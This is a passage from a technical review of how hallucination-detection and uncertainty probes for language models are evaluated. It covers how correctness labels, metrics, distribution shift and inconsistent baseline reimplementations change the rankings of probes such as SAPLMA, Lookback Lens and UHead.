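A single score for a long text may not be useful, even if it is accurate. When Srey and colleagues prompted Qwen-3-8B for a biography of the actress Gemma Arterton, the output correctly included her role in *Quantum of Solace* but also listed *The Golden Compass*, in which she did not appear. A reader given one score for the whole biography might know to distrust it, but not which film to check.

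Their data also show why yes/no labels for whole answers are a problem. In one set of 50 biographies, Qwen-3-8B made 682 claims, or about 14 per biography, and 67 per cent were correct. If errors were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of the biographies would contain no errors. For descriptions of events, 89 per cent of the claims were correct, but on the same assumption only about 20 per cent of the texts would contain no errors. Errors probably cluster, so the real shares of error-free texts may be higher. Still, a label for whether a biography contains any error would almost always be "yes", leaving a probe few error-free biographies to learn from.

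A system that decides whether to show an answer needs one score for the whole text, while a system that highlights doubtful passages needs a score for each claim. It is hard to derive either kind of score from the other. For example, the average claim score estimates how much of a text is correct, but not whether its most important claim is correct.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes the entity probe that ProbeDrift tested on whole answers. The probe is linear and is trained together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes the language model's behaviour. Each entity in the training examples has its own label. The examples come from LongFact and LongFact++, which contain long factual answers, and from TriviaQA.

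An entity covers only a few tokens, so the probe can flag it while the model is still writing. But a probe trained only on entities could miss errors in other words. In the Canberra answer, *Canberra*, *Australia* and *Sydney* are all real places, and the error is in *north*.

In ProbeDrift's test on whole answers, the released probes had a PRR of 0.50 on SciQ, 0.37 on TriviaQA and 0.26 on CoQA, but between −0.05 and 0.01 on the three datasets with long answers. The probes' training data included TriviaQA, yet their score on it was well below the 0.74 that SAPLMA reached after training on TriviaQA alone. Unfamiliar subject matter can't explain that gap, so the change from entities to whole answers may be partly responsible.

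Claim-level probes cover a wider range of errors. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) used simple probes on final hidden states. Srey and colleagues report that these probes detected factual errors well and also worked on other subjects and on text from other models.

In Srey and colleagues' own claim-level test, the model that splits the finished text into claims also copies the shortest passage that supports each claim and records where that passage begins and ends. Passages for different claims may overlap.

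For the Canberra answer, this would separate the claim about the capital from the claim about the direction. Pooling is still necessary, but over fewer tokens. If the second claim's passage is "north of Sydney", its mean uncertainty is 0.33, compared with 0.10 for the whole answer. The method needs an extra model, which in this design can start only after the text is finished.

Adding labels from one subject does little to improve a probe on other subjects. When Srey and colleagues increased the number of labelled biography claims for Qwen-3-8B from 64 to 256, the AUROC of a linear probe on the last hidden state rose by 0.13 on the same set of biographies, but by an average of 0.04 on the eight other sets. One of those eight contains biographies of different people, and the gain there was 0.05. The prompts for the two sets of biographies differ by one word, but 33 per cent of the claims in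 the first set were correct and 67 per cent in the second. Han and colleagues' finding that probes work on new subjects may therefore depend on how similar the texts are in other respects.

### Reasoning before the answer

Asking a model to explain its reasoning changes the number of tokens and the hidden states that lead to the answer. If a 60-token explanation comes before a three-token answer, an average over all 63 tokens gives the answer less than 5 per cent of the weight.

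Srey and colleagues tested three prompts on multiple-choice questions from ARC and CommonsenseQA. One asked for only the final answer, one for a single sentence of reasoning first, and one for step-by-step reasoning. They used Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B and turned off the models' built-in thinking modes, so that the models reasoned only when prompted to.

Reasoning often made it harder for probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, though it didn't reduce the models' accuracy. Probes generally did worst with a single sentence of reasoning. They did better with step-by-step reasoning, and occasionally matched or beat their results on direct answers. Srey and colleagues suggest that a one-sentence explanation adds stock phrases that carry little information about correctness, while a longer one contains more of the actual working.

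The effect also depends on the task. Results on StrategyQA were broadly similar, but on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reasoning improved both the accuracy of Gemma's answers and the probes. Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers as a default because they need less computation and give more stable results, but they don't claim that reasoning always harms probes.

Two further tests on Gemma's StrategyQA answers examined whether dilution explains the loss. Both used another model to mark which sentences contributed to the reasoning.

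- **Removing text.** They deleted the sentences that didn't contribute, or everything except the final answer, and ran the shortened text through the model again. This changes the remaining tokens' hidden states, because those tokens can no longer attend to the deleted text.
- **Changing only the pooling.** They kept the full text and its original signals, but averaged over only the reasoning tokens or only the answer tokens.

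Averaging over only the reasoning tokens usually had a modest effect and sometimes helped. Removing the extra sentences changed the results more for several features, which suggests that these sentences affect the hidden states of the tokens around them as well as diluting the average.

Averaging over only the answer tokens improved some hidden-state features but made several probability features much worse. The probability features probably got worse because the explanation often settles the answer before the model states it. After a model has written "so the answer must be yes", it will usually give *yes* a very high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Any uncertainty would then show up in the probabilities of earlier tokens, which this average leaves out.

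## How correctness labels and metrics change the ranking

A probe's result depends partly on how the researcher labels answers as correct or incorrect, and on which metric compares those labels with the probe's confidence. Changing either one can change the ranking, even if the probes stay the same. Liang and colleagues point out that papers often leave the definition of correctness implicit, label answers in different ways and compare the results anyway.

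### One paraphrase and one error under four labels

Suppose the reference answer to a question is "Canberra is the capital city of Australia, and it lies inland, about 250 kilometres southwest of Sydney." One model gives the same facts in other words: "Sydney lies about 250 km northeast of the Australian capital, Canberra, which is inland." Another model repeats the reference but writes *north* instead of *southwest*.

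Exact match scores an answer 1 only if its text is the same as the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Both answers score 0.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. The usual version, F1, is

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The paraphrase shares only four words with the reference in the same order (*lies*, *about*, *250* and *of*), so it scores 2 × 4 ÷ (14 + 17) = 0.26. The wrong answer shares 16 of its 17 words with the reference and scores 0.94.

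AlignScore should give the paraphrase a high score and the wrong answer a low one, but it uses a small language model that could miss a single wrong word or fail to recognize that the two directions are equivalent. A language-model judge is a larger model prompted to compare the answer with the reference. It should accept the paraphrase. Its score for the wrong answer depends partly on the prompt, because a judge that can give partial credit may give some for the correct capital.

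AUROC also needs yes/no labels, so researchers must choose a threshold for graded scores. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital is Canberra" has a ROUGE-L of 0.40. It counts as correct at the threshold of 0.3 used in *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), but as incorrect at the 0.5 that Srey and colleagues use. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists papers with ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.

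### Training labels and test labels

Researchers train a probe to predict the correctness labels in the training set, then compare its scores with the labels in the test set. Changing the training labels produces a different probe, while changing the test labels only changes how the same probe is evaluated.

Stacey and colleagues evaluated the same probes against several correctness labels. For the middle-layer SAPLMA probe on Llama-3.1-8B's short answers, PRR at far shift was 0.35 with AlignScore and 0.48 with a GPT-5 judge. Most of the increase came from SciQ, where PRR rose from 0.35 to 0.63. On TriviaQA it rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

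Marking the same answers with a different correctness metric can also reverse a ranking. At near shift, SATMD-MSP beats UHead by 0.32 to 0.17 with AlignScore, but UHead beats SATMD-MSP by 0.32 to 0.10 with exact match. At far shift, however, MSP's lead over SAPLMA grows with exact match, as MSP rises from 0.57 to 0.69 and SAPLMA falls from 0.35 to 0.33.

Stacey and colleagues then varied both labels. The table shows the PRR of the middle-layer SAPLMA probe on PubMedQA, the only dataset in this experiment with long answers.

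| Training label | Test label | In-distribution | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | ROUGE-L | 0.40 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Judge | ROUGE-L | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

In-distribution, the probe trained on judge labels has a PRR of 0.69 when the judge labels the test answers and −0.08 when AlignScore labels them. The answers and the probe's confidence scores are the same in both cases. These figures come from one dataset and one model, but the gap is far larger than the run-to-run variation that Stacey and colleagues measured elsewhere.

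In the near-shift column, how badly a probe appears to fail on long answers depends on the labels used to evaluate it. A probe trained on AlignScore seems to collapse, with a PRR of 0.04, but the same probe scores 0.32 when evaluated against the judge's labels. A probe trained on the judge's labels also scores 0.32 in that evaluation. At far shift the training labels do seem to matter, since the two probes score 0.06 and 0.46 against the judge's labels.

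Part of the disagreement may come from answers that consist only of "yes" or "no". Stacey and colleagues found that these get low AlignScores, and a single word can't overlap much with a long reference, so ROUGE-L will be low too. A judge can accept a "yes" if it matches the reference's conclusion. A probe trained on the judge's labels might then assign high confidence to answers with low AlignScore and ROUGE-L values, which would explain its negative scores. Stacey and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

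The choice of correctness label matters less for short answers. Averaged over SciQ and TriviaQA, the probe trained on judge labels has an in-distribution PRR of 0.86 when evaluated against the judge and 0.66 against AlignScore. The probe trained on AlignScore has a PRR of 0.74 against the judge and 0.69 against AlignScore. Each probe does better than the other on the label it was trained on.

### Checking the labels against people

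Human judgement is the obvious way to choose between two labels that disagree. In a small check by Stacey and colleagues, one of the researchers compared pairs of examples and judged which answer was more correct, without seeing the automatic scores. Many pairs were equally good or bad, including 81 per cent of those from SciQ. The researcher continued until each dataset had 50 pairs with a clear preference.

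Somers' D measures agreement. It is the number of pairs that a label orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, 33 correct and 17 incorrect pairs give (33 − 17) ÷ 50 = 0.32. The table includes 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Label | SciQ | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58) | 0.76 (0.64 to 0.88) | 0.00 |
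| ROUGE-L | 0.86 (0.72 to 0.96) | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.24 to 0.72) |
| AlignScore | 0.84 (0.68 to 0.96) | 0.84 (0.68 to 0.96) | 0.32 (0.04 to 0.56) |
| Judge | 0.80 (0.68 to 0.90) | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.00) | 0.52 (0.30 to 0.74) |

All the labels except exact match do well on short answers. On XSum summaries, the intervals are so wide that AlignScore could be nearly useless or about as good as the judge. The check didn't include PubMedQA, so it doesn't show which label to trust in the crossed experiment.

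Srey and colleagues compared automatic labels with a human annotator's labels on 300 Qwen-3-8B answers, 100 from each of three datasets. They used a threshold of 0.5 for ROUGE-L and AlignScore. The table gives the percentage of matching labels, followed by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Label | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
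|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% (0.68) | 55% (0.23) | 95% (0.76) |
| AlignScore | 87% (0.73) | 60% (0.22) | 95% (0.76) |
| Gemini judge | 98% (0.96) | 94% (0.82) | 97% (0.88) |

AlignScore does well on SciQ in the first check but poorly in the second. The threshold may be the reason. If correct answers scored 0.4 and incorrect ones 0.1, AlignScore would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, but a threshold of 0.5 would label all the correct answers as wrong. The two checks also used answers from different language models.

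A judge that works on short answers may not work on longer text. When Srey and colleagues tested the same Gemini judge on 104 claims about books, it labelled every claim as true. Giving every claim the same label results in a kappa of 0, however many of the claims are true. They used GPT-5.4-Mini for the longer texts instead.

Srey and colleagues also trained probes on ROUGE, AlignScore or judge labels for Qwen-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, keeping the test labels fixed. Judge labels consistently gave the highest AUROC. The researchers treat the judge's labels as the ground truth, so the same judge presumably marked the test answers, which would favour the probes trained on its labels. ProbeDrift's results on short answers show how large that advantage can be. But on these three datasets the judge agreed with the human annotator at least 94 per cent of the time, so predicting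 its labels is close to predicting correctness. ROUGE-L labels on SciQ were wrong almost half the time, which would make them poor training data whichever test labels were used.

### When the label and the score both depend on length

Random labelling errors make every method look worse but don't favour any of them. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers labelled correct really are correct, 90 per cent of those labelled incorrect really are incorrect, and the errors are unrelated to confidence. Then

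measured AUROC = 0.8 × true AUROC + 0.1

Two probes with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.74 and 0.66, so they would stay in the same order.

Errors that depend on answer length are more serious, because many uncertainty scores depend on length too. Suppose a model answers eight questions, each with a one-word reference answer. For simplicity, the table shows every answer as if the question were about Australia's capital. Each word is one token, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.95, so its confidence depends only on length.

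| Answers | Text | Really correct? | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Canberra | yes | 1.00 | correct | 0.95 |
| 2 | Sydney | no | 0 | incorrect | 0.95 |
| 2 | The capital of Australia is Canberra | yes | 0.29 | incorrect | 0.74 |
| 2 | The capital of Australia is Sydney | no | 0 | incorrect | 0.74 |

Half of the short answers and half of the long ones are correct, so length doesn't predict correctness. With the true labels, MSP has an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. With the ROUGE-L labels, two answers count as correct and six as incorrect, which gives twelve pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The answer labeled correct has the higher MSP in eight pairs and ties in the other four. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83.

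Santilli and colleagues proved that any bias shared by the uncertainty score and the correctness label, such as a length bias, systematically distorts AUROC. They then tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness labels, using four language models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the label, and the relative positions of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed the most. Answer length alone, in tokens or characters, was a competitive uncertainty score under labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last under judge labels.

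Santilli and colleagues also had four people label each of 450 answers. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels, and AlignScore showed no dependence on answer length. ROUGE-L's F1 version favoured short answers. Its recall version avoids this by measuring only how much of the reference appears in the answer, but it would give a perfect score to "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra". They recommend using a prompted judge and checking it against human labels for each new task. They warn that if the judge model also helps produce the uncertainty score, its mistakes may match the score's.

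Length bias in ROUGE-L can affect trained probes during both training and evaluation. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels can learn to detect long answers, and if the test labels also come from ROUGE-L, doing so inflates its score.

### How far scores fall under a judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how much ROUGE-L had affected results for six methods that need no training. They used answers from instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The next table shows the AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. EigenScore measures how consistent the hidden states are across sampled answers, eRank estimates how many independent directions the hidden states span, and LogDet measures their spread within one answer.

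| Method | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity loses most of its advantage over chance. Janiak and colleagues describe the drop in perplexity's score as 45.9 per cent, but they divide the difference by the lower score. The drop is 31 per cent of the original score of 0.852.

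This is the most extreme case in the main results. With Llama's answers to TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher under the judge (0.832) than under ROUGE-L (0.769). Putting five example answers in the prompt reduced the gap between the labels in most cases, probably because the model then wrote answers in the same format as the reference answers.

Their evidence for trusting the judge comes from 200 of Mistral's answers, each labelled by three people. People agreed with only 40 per cent of ROUGE-L's error labels, compared with 74 per cent of the judge's. But the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't describe typical answers.

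Janiak and colleagues also report that simple length measures, such as the mean and standard deviation of answer lengths, can match or beat semantic entropy at detecting errors. Santilli and colleagues, however, found that length ranked last when a judge labelled correctness. Both findings could be right, because length may be a legitimate signal only for some models and prompts, where answers get longer or vary more in length on questions the model can't answer correctly. Length becomes misleading when the label itself penalises it. For example, writing "Canberra" six times instead of once adds no error but lowers ROUGE-L from 1 to 0.29.

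### Different metrics reward different parts of the ranking

Even with perfect labels, two metrics can rank the same two probes differently. Suppose both probes assign the same six confidence values to six answers, but in a different order.

| Answer | Correct? | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C | yes | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| D | no | 0.95 | 0.75 |
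| E | no | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| F | no | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Each probe makes one bad mistake. The first ranks a wrong answer highest in confidence, and the second ranks a correct answer lowest.

| Metric | First probe | Second probe | Better probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| PRR | 0.01 | 0.58 | second |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.83 | 0.64 | first |
| Expected calibration error | 0.35 | 0.45 | first |

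AUROC counts every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer equally, wherever the pair falls in the ranking. Each probe ranks six of the nine pairs correctly.

PRR gives more weight to the most confident answers, because they stay in the average as the system rejects the others. The first probe keeps D, a wrong answer, until the end, which cancels nearly all the benefit of rejecting E and F early. PRR therefore suits a system that answers only when it is confident.

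The area under the precision-recall curve here treats errors as the cases to find, as Srey and colleagues do. Each time the probe flags one of the three errors, we calculate the share of answers flagged so far that are wrong, and the metric is the average of those three shares. The first probe flags F and E before the other answers and D last, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.83. This metric gives more weight to the least confident answers, so it suits a system that sends a few doubtful answers to a person to check.

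Expected calibration error does not measure how well a probe ranks answers. Compressing the second probe's scores into the range from 0.51 to 0.59 without changing their order would cut its calibration error from 0.45 to below 0.1 and leave the other three metrics unchanged.

No formula can convert a PRR into an AUROC. In the example, both probes have an AUROC of 0.67 on the same answers with the same labels, but one has a PRR of 0.01 and the other 0.58. PRR also depends on the share of correct answers as well as their order, and Stacey and colleagues calculate it from graded labels, which AUROC can't use. Converting a published result therefore requires the original confidence scores and labels for each answer.

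Srey and colleagues compared 19 features on familiar data. AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve give mostly the same ranking, and the same four features have the best average ranks on both. Ranking by calibration error instead moves the ten highest output probabilities from ninth to second and the average hidden state from first to eighth.

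## Why published comparisons do not line up

Even when two papers use the same labels and metric, their results may not be comparable. The papers may use different datasets, baselines and kinds of distribution shift, and they may use the same name for different methods.

### What the papers tested

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers from 2024 onwards that train uncertainty probes or similar methods. Three do not test on shifted data. The other 13 each use one or more of three kinds of shift: leaving one dataset out of the training mix, training on a single dataset from the same task, and training only on other tasks. No two of the 13 use the same set of shifted test datasets.

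The table counts all 13 papers, then the seven whose method had a better average result on shifted data than every baseline in the paper. A strong supervised baseline is a linear probe or small network on a hidden state from any layer except the first and last.

| Evaluation | All 13 papers | The seven with a winning method |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of shift | 6 | 4 |
| Two kinds of shift | 7 | 3 |
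| All three kinds | 0 | 0 |
| No strong supervised baseline | 8 | 4 |
| No untrained baseline from token probabilities | 6 | 4 |
| Both baselines | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic test data only | 3 | 2 |

61 per cent of the papers lack a strong supervised baseline, and 46 per cent lack an untrained one. Stacey and colleagues also say that 54 per cent test only one kind of shift, but their table lists six such papers, or 46 per cent. The 54 per cent seems to be the share that test two kinds.

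None of the seven winning methods was compared with both token probabilities and a suitable hidden-state probe. The papers on UHead and SATMD include token probabilities, but their hidden-state baseline reads the last layer, which did much worse than the middle layer under shift in ProbeDrift. The Lookback Lens paper includes a suitable hidden-state probe but no token-probability baseline, even though one such baseline, MSP, beats nearly every probe on unfamiliar short answers. The seven claims may still be true, but the missing baseline could have beaten the winning method in any of these papers. Kossen and colleagues' paper on semantic entropy probes, which isn't one of the seven, is the only one that includes both baselines.

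The count of eight papers without a strong supervised baseline may be too low, because the definition of "strong" is loose. Lookback Lens counts as having a strong baseline, although that baseline is a probe on layer 28 of a 32-layer model. In ProbeDrift, probes at that depth, 12 layers after the middle, had an average far-shift PRR of 0.11, compared with 0.20 for probes on the middle layer.

The survey isn't exhaustive either. For example, it omits the 2024 paper by CH-Wang and colleagues, which Stacey and colleagues cite elsewhere as evidence of poor robustness. Stacey and colleagues also suggest that positive claims often come from synthetic tests, but the table offers little support for this. Two of the seven winning papers used synthetic tests, as did one of the other six.

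### Six methods side by side

The next table compares six methods as their original papers present them. Dakhmouche and colleagues use the Bayesian Linear Lens to predict each layer from the one before. For the four methods in the survey, the last two columns follow Stacey and colleagues' classification.

| Method | Layers | Feature | Tokens | Label | Metric | Shift | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
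| SAPLMA | one, from 16 to 32 | hidden state | last | true or false statement | accuracy | one topic left out | prompting, BERT vectors |
| Semantic entropy probe | five adjacent | hidden state | last | high or low semantic entropy | AUROC | one dataset left out | token probabilities, intermediate-layer probe |
| Lookback Lens | all | lookback ratios | mean | GPT-4o's marks | AUROC | other datasets and tasks | intermediate-layer probe |
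| UHead | all | attention weights, top probabilities | transformer, then mean | GPT-4o's marks | PR-AUC | other subjects | token probabilities, last-layer probe |
| SATMD | all | distances from correct answers | mean | automatic correctness score | PRR | one dataset left out | token probabilities, last-layer probe |
| Bayesian Linear Lens | all | each layer's change, given the layer before | last | answer key | AUROC | none | token probability, all-layer probe |

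The counts below show how many columns differ between each pair of methods. Leaving out a topic and leaving out a dataset count as the same kind of shift.

| | SAPLMA | Semantic entropy probe | Lookback Lens | UHead | SATMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 4 | | | | |
| Lookback Lens | 7 | 6 | | | |
| UHead | 7 | 7 | 5 | | |
| SATMD | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | |
| Bayesian Linear Lens | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

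The two most similar papers differ in four of the table's seven columns, and pairs differ in 5.7 on average. So if one paper reports a higher score than another, we can't tell which choice was responsible. The table also leaves out the language model, the datasets and the amount of training data. Azaria and Mitchell trained each SAPLMA classifier on roughly 5,000 statements, while UHead used 57,671 labelled claims and the Bayesian Linear Lens used about 100,000 questions.

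Some of the labels measure different properties. Liang and colleagues distinguish the target of an evaluation, such as correctness or faithfulness to a supplied text, from the criterion that decides whether an answer meets it. SAPLMA's target is truth. Lookback Lens's target is support from the documents in the prompt, so a summary that repeats an article's mistake counts as good. A semantic entropy probe's target is how much the model's answers vary.

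### One name, several methods

Researchers usually compare a new method with older ones by rebuilding them, and the rebuilt version often keeps the name but not the design. SAPLMA is an example:

| Version | Layer | Tokens | Probe | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's original | 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32 | last token of a statement | three-stage network | true or false |
| ProbeDrift | middle or last | mean over the answer | three-stage network | AlignScore, from 0 to 1 |
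| Factorised study | last | last token of the answer | linear | correct or incorrect |

Srey and colleagues' factorised study of 19 features includes one called "Embedding (last)", which they credit to Azaria and Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell tested the last layer, but on held-out topics it performed worst of the five layers they tested for both language models.

ProbeDrift shows how much SAPLMA's performance on unfamiliar data can depend on which layer and tokens its network reads. Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, its far-shift PRR is 0.25 with the middle layer's mean over the answer, 0.09 with the middle layer's last token, and −0.05 with the last layer's mean. In-distribution, all three score between 0.52 and 0.58. A paper that reports beating "SAPLMA" on unfamiliar data may therefore have beaten a fairly good probe or one that does no better than chance.

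Papers use "MSP" for at least three different calculations. The last column of the table below shows the result of each for the earlier example, "The capital is Canberra.", whose five tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.98.

| Where | Meaning of MSP | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeDrift | maximum sequence probability | product over the tokens | 0.58 |
| Factorised study | maximum sequence probability | mean of the highest probability at each step | 0.90 |
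| Bayesian Linear Lens | maximum softmax probability | probability of the one answer token, here *Canberra* | 0.70 |

The product and the mean of the token probabilities can also rank answers differently. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.80, and another is ten tokens with probability 0.97 each. The short answer has the higher product (0.80 against 0.74), but the long answer has the higher mean (0.97 against 0.80).

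Averaging over tokens can make a large difference. Stacey and colleagues also tested perplexity, which is based on the average log probability per token. On SciQ, perplexity had a PRR of 0.20 with Llama and 0.18 with Gemma, compared with 0.58 and 0.61 for MSP. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the two measures' PRRs were within 0.04 of each other.

MSP scores 0.57 in both of the large studies, but this is a coincidence. In ProbeDrift, the score is a PRR on Llama's short answers, where 0 is chance, and almost no probe beats MSP under shift. In the factorised study, it is an average AUROC on familiar data, where 0.5 is chance, and MSP's average rank is 14th of 19. The MSP formula is only one possible reason for the difference in relative performance. Srey and colleagues also feed MSP to a trained probe instead of using it directly, and four of their seven datasets have yes/no or multiple-choice answers.

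UHead changed even more when other researchers reused it. ProbeDrift's version scores whole answers instead of single claims and is trained on 1,800 labelled examples, about 1/32 as many as the original. The factorised study's attention feature, which Srey and colleagues credit to Shelmanov and colleagues, keeps the attention to the two preceding tokens but drops the transformer and averages over the answer. Neither study therefore shows how well the published UHead works.

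There are good reasons for these changes. Stacey and colleagues score whole answers with UHead to compare it with the other methods, and because labels for single claims are expensive. But comparing methods on the same task often requires changing them, and the results then apply to the changed versions.

### The lookback ratio in two studies

Lookback ratios nearly match the best hidden state on in-distribution data in the factorised study, but they score far below hidden states in ProbeDrift. Their in-distribution PRR on short answers in ProbeDrift is 0.27 with Llama and 0.34 with Gemma, while SAPLMA on the middle layer scores 0.63 and 0.58.

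Both studies also use the feature outside its original setting, since a TriviaQA prompt contains a question but no source text to look back at. The original reason for using the feature therefore can't explain why it works so well in the factorised study.

The two studies differ in at least nine ways:

| Difference | Factorised study | ProbeDrift | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting method | gradient descent, stopped early | exact least squares | partly |
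| Test label | correct or incorrect, from a judge or answer key | AlignScore | hardly |
| Training label | the same | AlignScore | untested |
| Metric | AUROC | PRR | not on its own |
| Datasets | three short-answer, two yes/no, two multiple-choice | three short-answer | untested |
| Language models | five | two | untested |
| Training answers | about 800 | 1,800 | no |
| Input scaling | standardised | not described | not with exact least squares |
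| Formula | ratio of average attention per token | described as the proportion of attention on the prompt | untested |

The choice of test label explains little of the disagreement. When Stacey and colleagues also scored the same probes with exact match, the lookback probe on Llama rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, while SAPLMA rose from 0.63 to 0.70. The metric can't fully explain the disagreement either. PRR and AUROC use different scales, but the studies differ in how the features compare within each one. Lookback ratios almost tie with a hidden state in one study and fall far behind in the other. The amount of training data should have favoured ProbeDrift.

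The fitting method is a more plausible explanation for the gap between lookback ratios and SAPLMA. In ProbeDrift's tests on the middle-layer hidden state, an exact linear fit scored 0.13 lower in-distribution than a linear probe trained by gradient descent. If exact fitting lowered the lookback-ratio score by the same amount, gradient descent would raise the score on Llama from 0.27 to about 0.40, closing only a third of the gap.

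The difference between the two language models also fits this explanation. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers of 16 heads, which gives 672 lookback ratios, compared with Llama's 1,024. Estimating the weights would add error of about 0.6 times the noise variance for Gemma and 1.3 times for Llama, by the least-squares formula given earlier. Lookback ratios score higher with Gemma, by 0.07 on short answers and 0.08 on long ones, though the models differ in many other ways.

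Another result suggests that the in-distribution probes did not extract all the useful information in the ratios. When Stacey and colleagues trained the Llama probe only on SAMSum's chat summaries, its PRR on the short-answer datasets was 0.40 with exact match as the test label, compared with 0.29 for probes trained on each dataset's own answers. Some weighted sum of the ratios can therefore reach 0.40 on these answers, but in-distribution training did not find it. Either the fitting method or the AlignScore training labels could be responsible. With AlignScore as the test label, the SAMSum probe scored 0.19 and the in-distribution probes scored 0.27.

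However, Stacey and colleagues also tested lookback ratios with SAPLMA's network instead of the linear fit, and still found them less effective than hidden states. Input scaling might have affected this result, since a network trained by gradient descent can learn slowly from inputs that vary little. The yes/no and multiple-choice datasets might also be unusually favourable to lookback ratios.

A small experiment could narrow down the cause of the gap, since both studies use TriviaQA, SciQ and a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could compute the lookback ratios once for one set of answers, then train four probes, one for each combination of fitting method and label type. Scoring each probe with both AUROC and PRR would give eight results per dataset. If lookback ratios matched the hidden state when the probe was trained by gradient descent on yes/no labels, the fitting method and labels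 would explain most of the gap. If the ratios still performed far worse, researchers could examine the other five datasets next.

### Recommendations for future papers

Stacey and colleagues recommend that future papers should:

- include strong baselines, namely an untrained score from token probabilities and a small network on the middle layer's hidden state;
- test both near and far shifts;
- reuse the shifted test sets of earlier papers instead of creating new ones;
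- test both short and long answers;
- report more of the cases where a method fails.

Using strong baselines is probably the easiest improvement, and the survey shows how much they are needed. But authors also need to give the exact formula for each baseline, because on SciQ, replacing MSP with perplexity would give a new method a far easier score to beat.

Shared test sets would remove one source of disagreement, and Stacey and colleagues have released their training and test splits as a Python library. But researchers could gradually tune their methods to those datasets, as Stacey and colleagues did to a small extent with HBO on SciQ.

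ProbeDrift usefully tests both near and far shifts, but its settings combine several changes, and the combination depends on the test dataset. Moving from summaries to SciQ changes both the task and the answer length, while moving from summaries to PubMedQA changes mainly the task, because PubMedQA's answers are about as long as the summaries. Even the same-task setting changes the answer length for SciQ, because MedQUAD's answers are long. Training on TriviaQA alone and testing on SciQ would keep both the task and the length about the same. ProbeDrift has no such setting, but the factorised study does, and its raw hidden states lost little performance there.

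The five recommendations don't cover the correctness label or repeated training, though ProbeDrift's own results show that both are important. The choice of label can turn a good result on PubMedQA into one no better than chance, and the starting weights alone can change a far-shift score by more than many of the differences between methods.

Following all this advice takes a lot of computing. ProbeDrift used more than 10,000 GPU hours for just over 2,000 probes, or about five hours each. For one language model, the full evaluation gives 30 scores per method (six test datasets in five settings). It needs only 16 training sets because some settings share training data. A smaller version, ProbeDriftLight, gives nine scores from seven training sets.

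ProbeDriftLight, the smaller version, works reasonably well for short answers. At far shift, its scores differ from the full version's by an average of 0.05. For long answers at near shift, the average difference is 0.09. Llama's scores in the full version all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, so the error is nearly as large as their whole range, and ProbeDriftLight can't rank methods in this setting. It has only one dataset with long answers, PubMedQA.

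The compute required also limits the size of the language models. ProbeDrift uses models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the factorised study uses models with 4 to 12 billion. Stacey and colleagues point out that earlier papers use similar sizes, which makes comparison easier but leaves open whether the same rankings hold for much larger models.

Publishing more of the data behind each result would make comparison easier without new experiments. A file with every question, answer, reference, label and probe score would let other researchers calculate any metric or apply a different judge. If the file also included the hidden states, they could compare layers. The states from every layer of a 32-layer model, averaged over the answer's tokens, come to 135,168 numbers per answer. At two bytes per number, the states for ProbeDrift's 11,000 test answers would take up about 3 gigabytes.
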